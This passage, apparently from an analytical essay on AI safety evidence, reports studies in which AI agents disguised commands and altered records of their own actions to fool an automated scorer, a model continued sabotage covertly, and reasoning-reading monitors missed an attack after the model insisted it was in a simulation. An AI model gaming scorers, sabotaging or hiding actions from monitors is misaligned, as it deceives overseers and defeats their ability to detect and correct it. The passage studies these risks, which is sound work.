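The agents' deception was also clumsy. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. The agents usually discussed these plans openly in their written reasoning and were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is what the first view predicts for models that are not yet good at concealment.

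Someone who expects no warning can accept all of this. The agents were cheating on a test, and a system concealing a larger goal would have had little reason to risk exposure for a better score. As with the refinery, frequent failures of one kind may be weak evidence about another kind. The methods the agents developed to fool a scorer could also hide their actions from people. Wijk and colleagues could count only the disguised commands they detected, all of them small in scale.

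Verma and Tkeshelashvili also cite evidence that concealment is becoming more common. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers placed Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage. It continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models, covertly in most of those cases. But it did not start any sabotage on its own in the institute's other tests.

A catastrophe could also follow lesser failures that nobody detects. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards caught only two of the three incidents, so a record based on them alone would have left out the most serious one, the attack by Mythos 5. They missed it because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation had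 misled them too.
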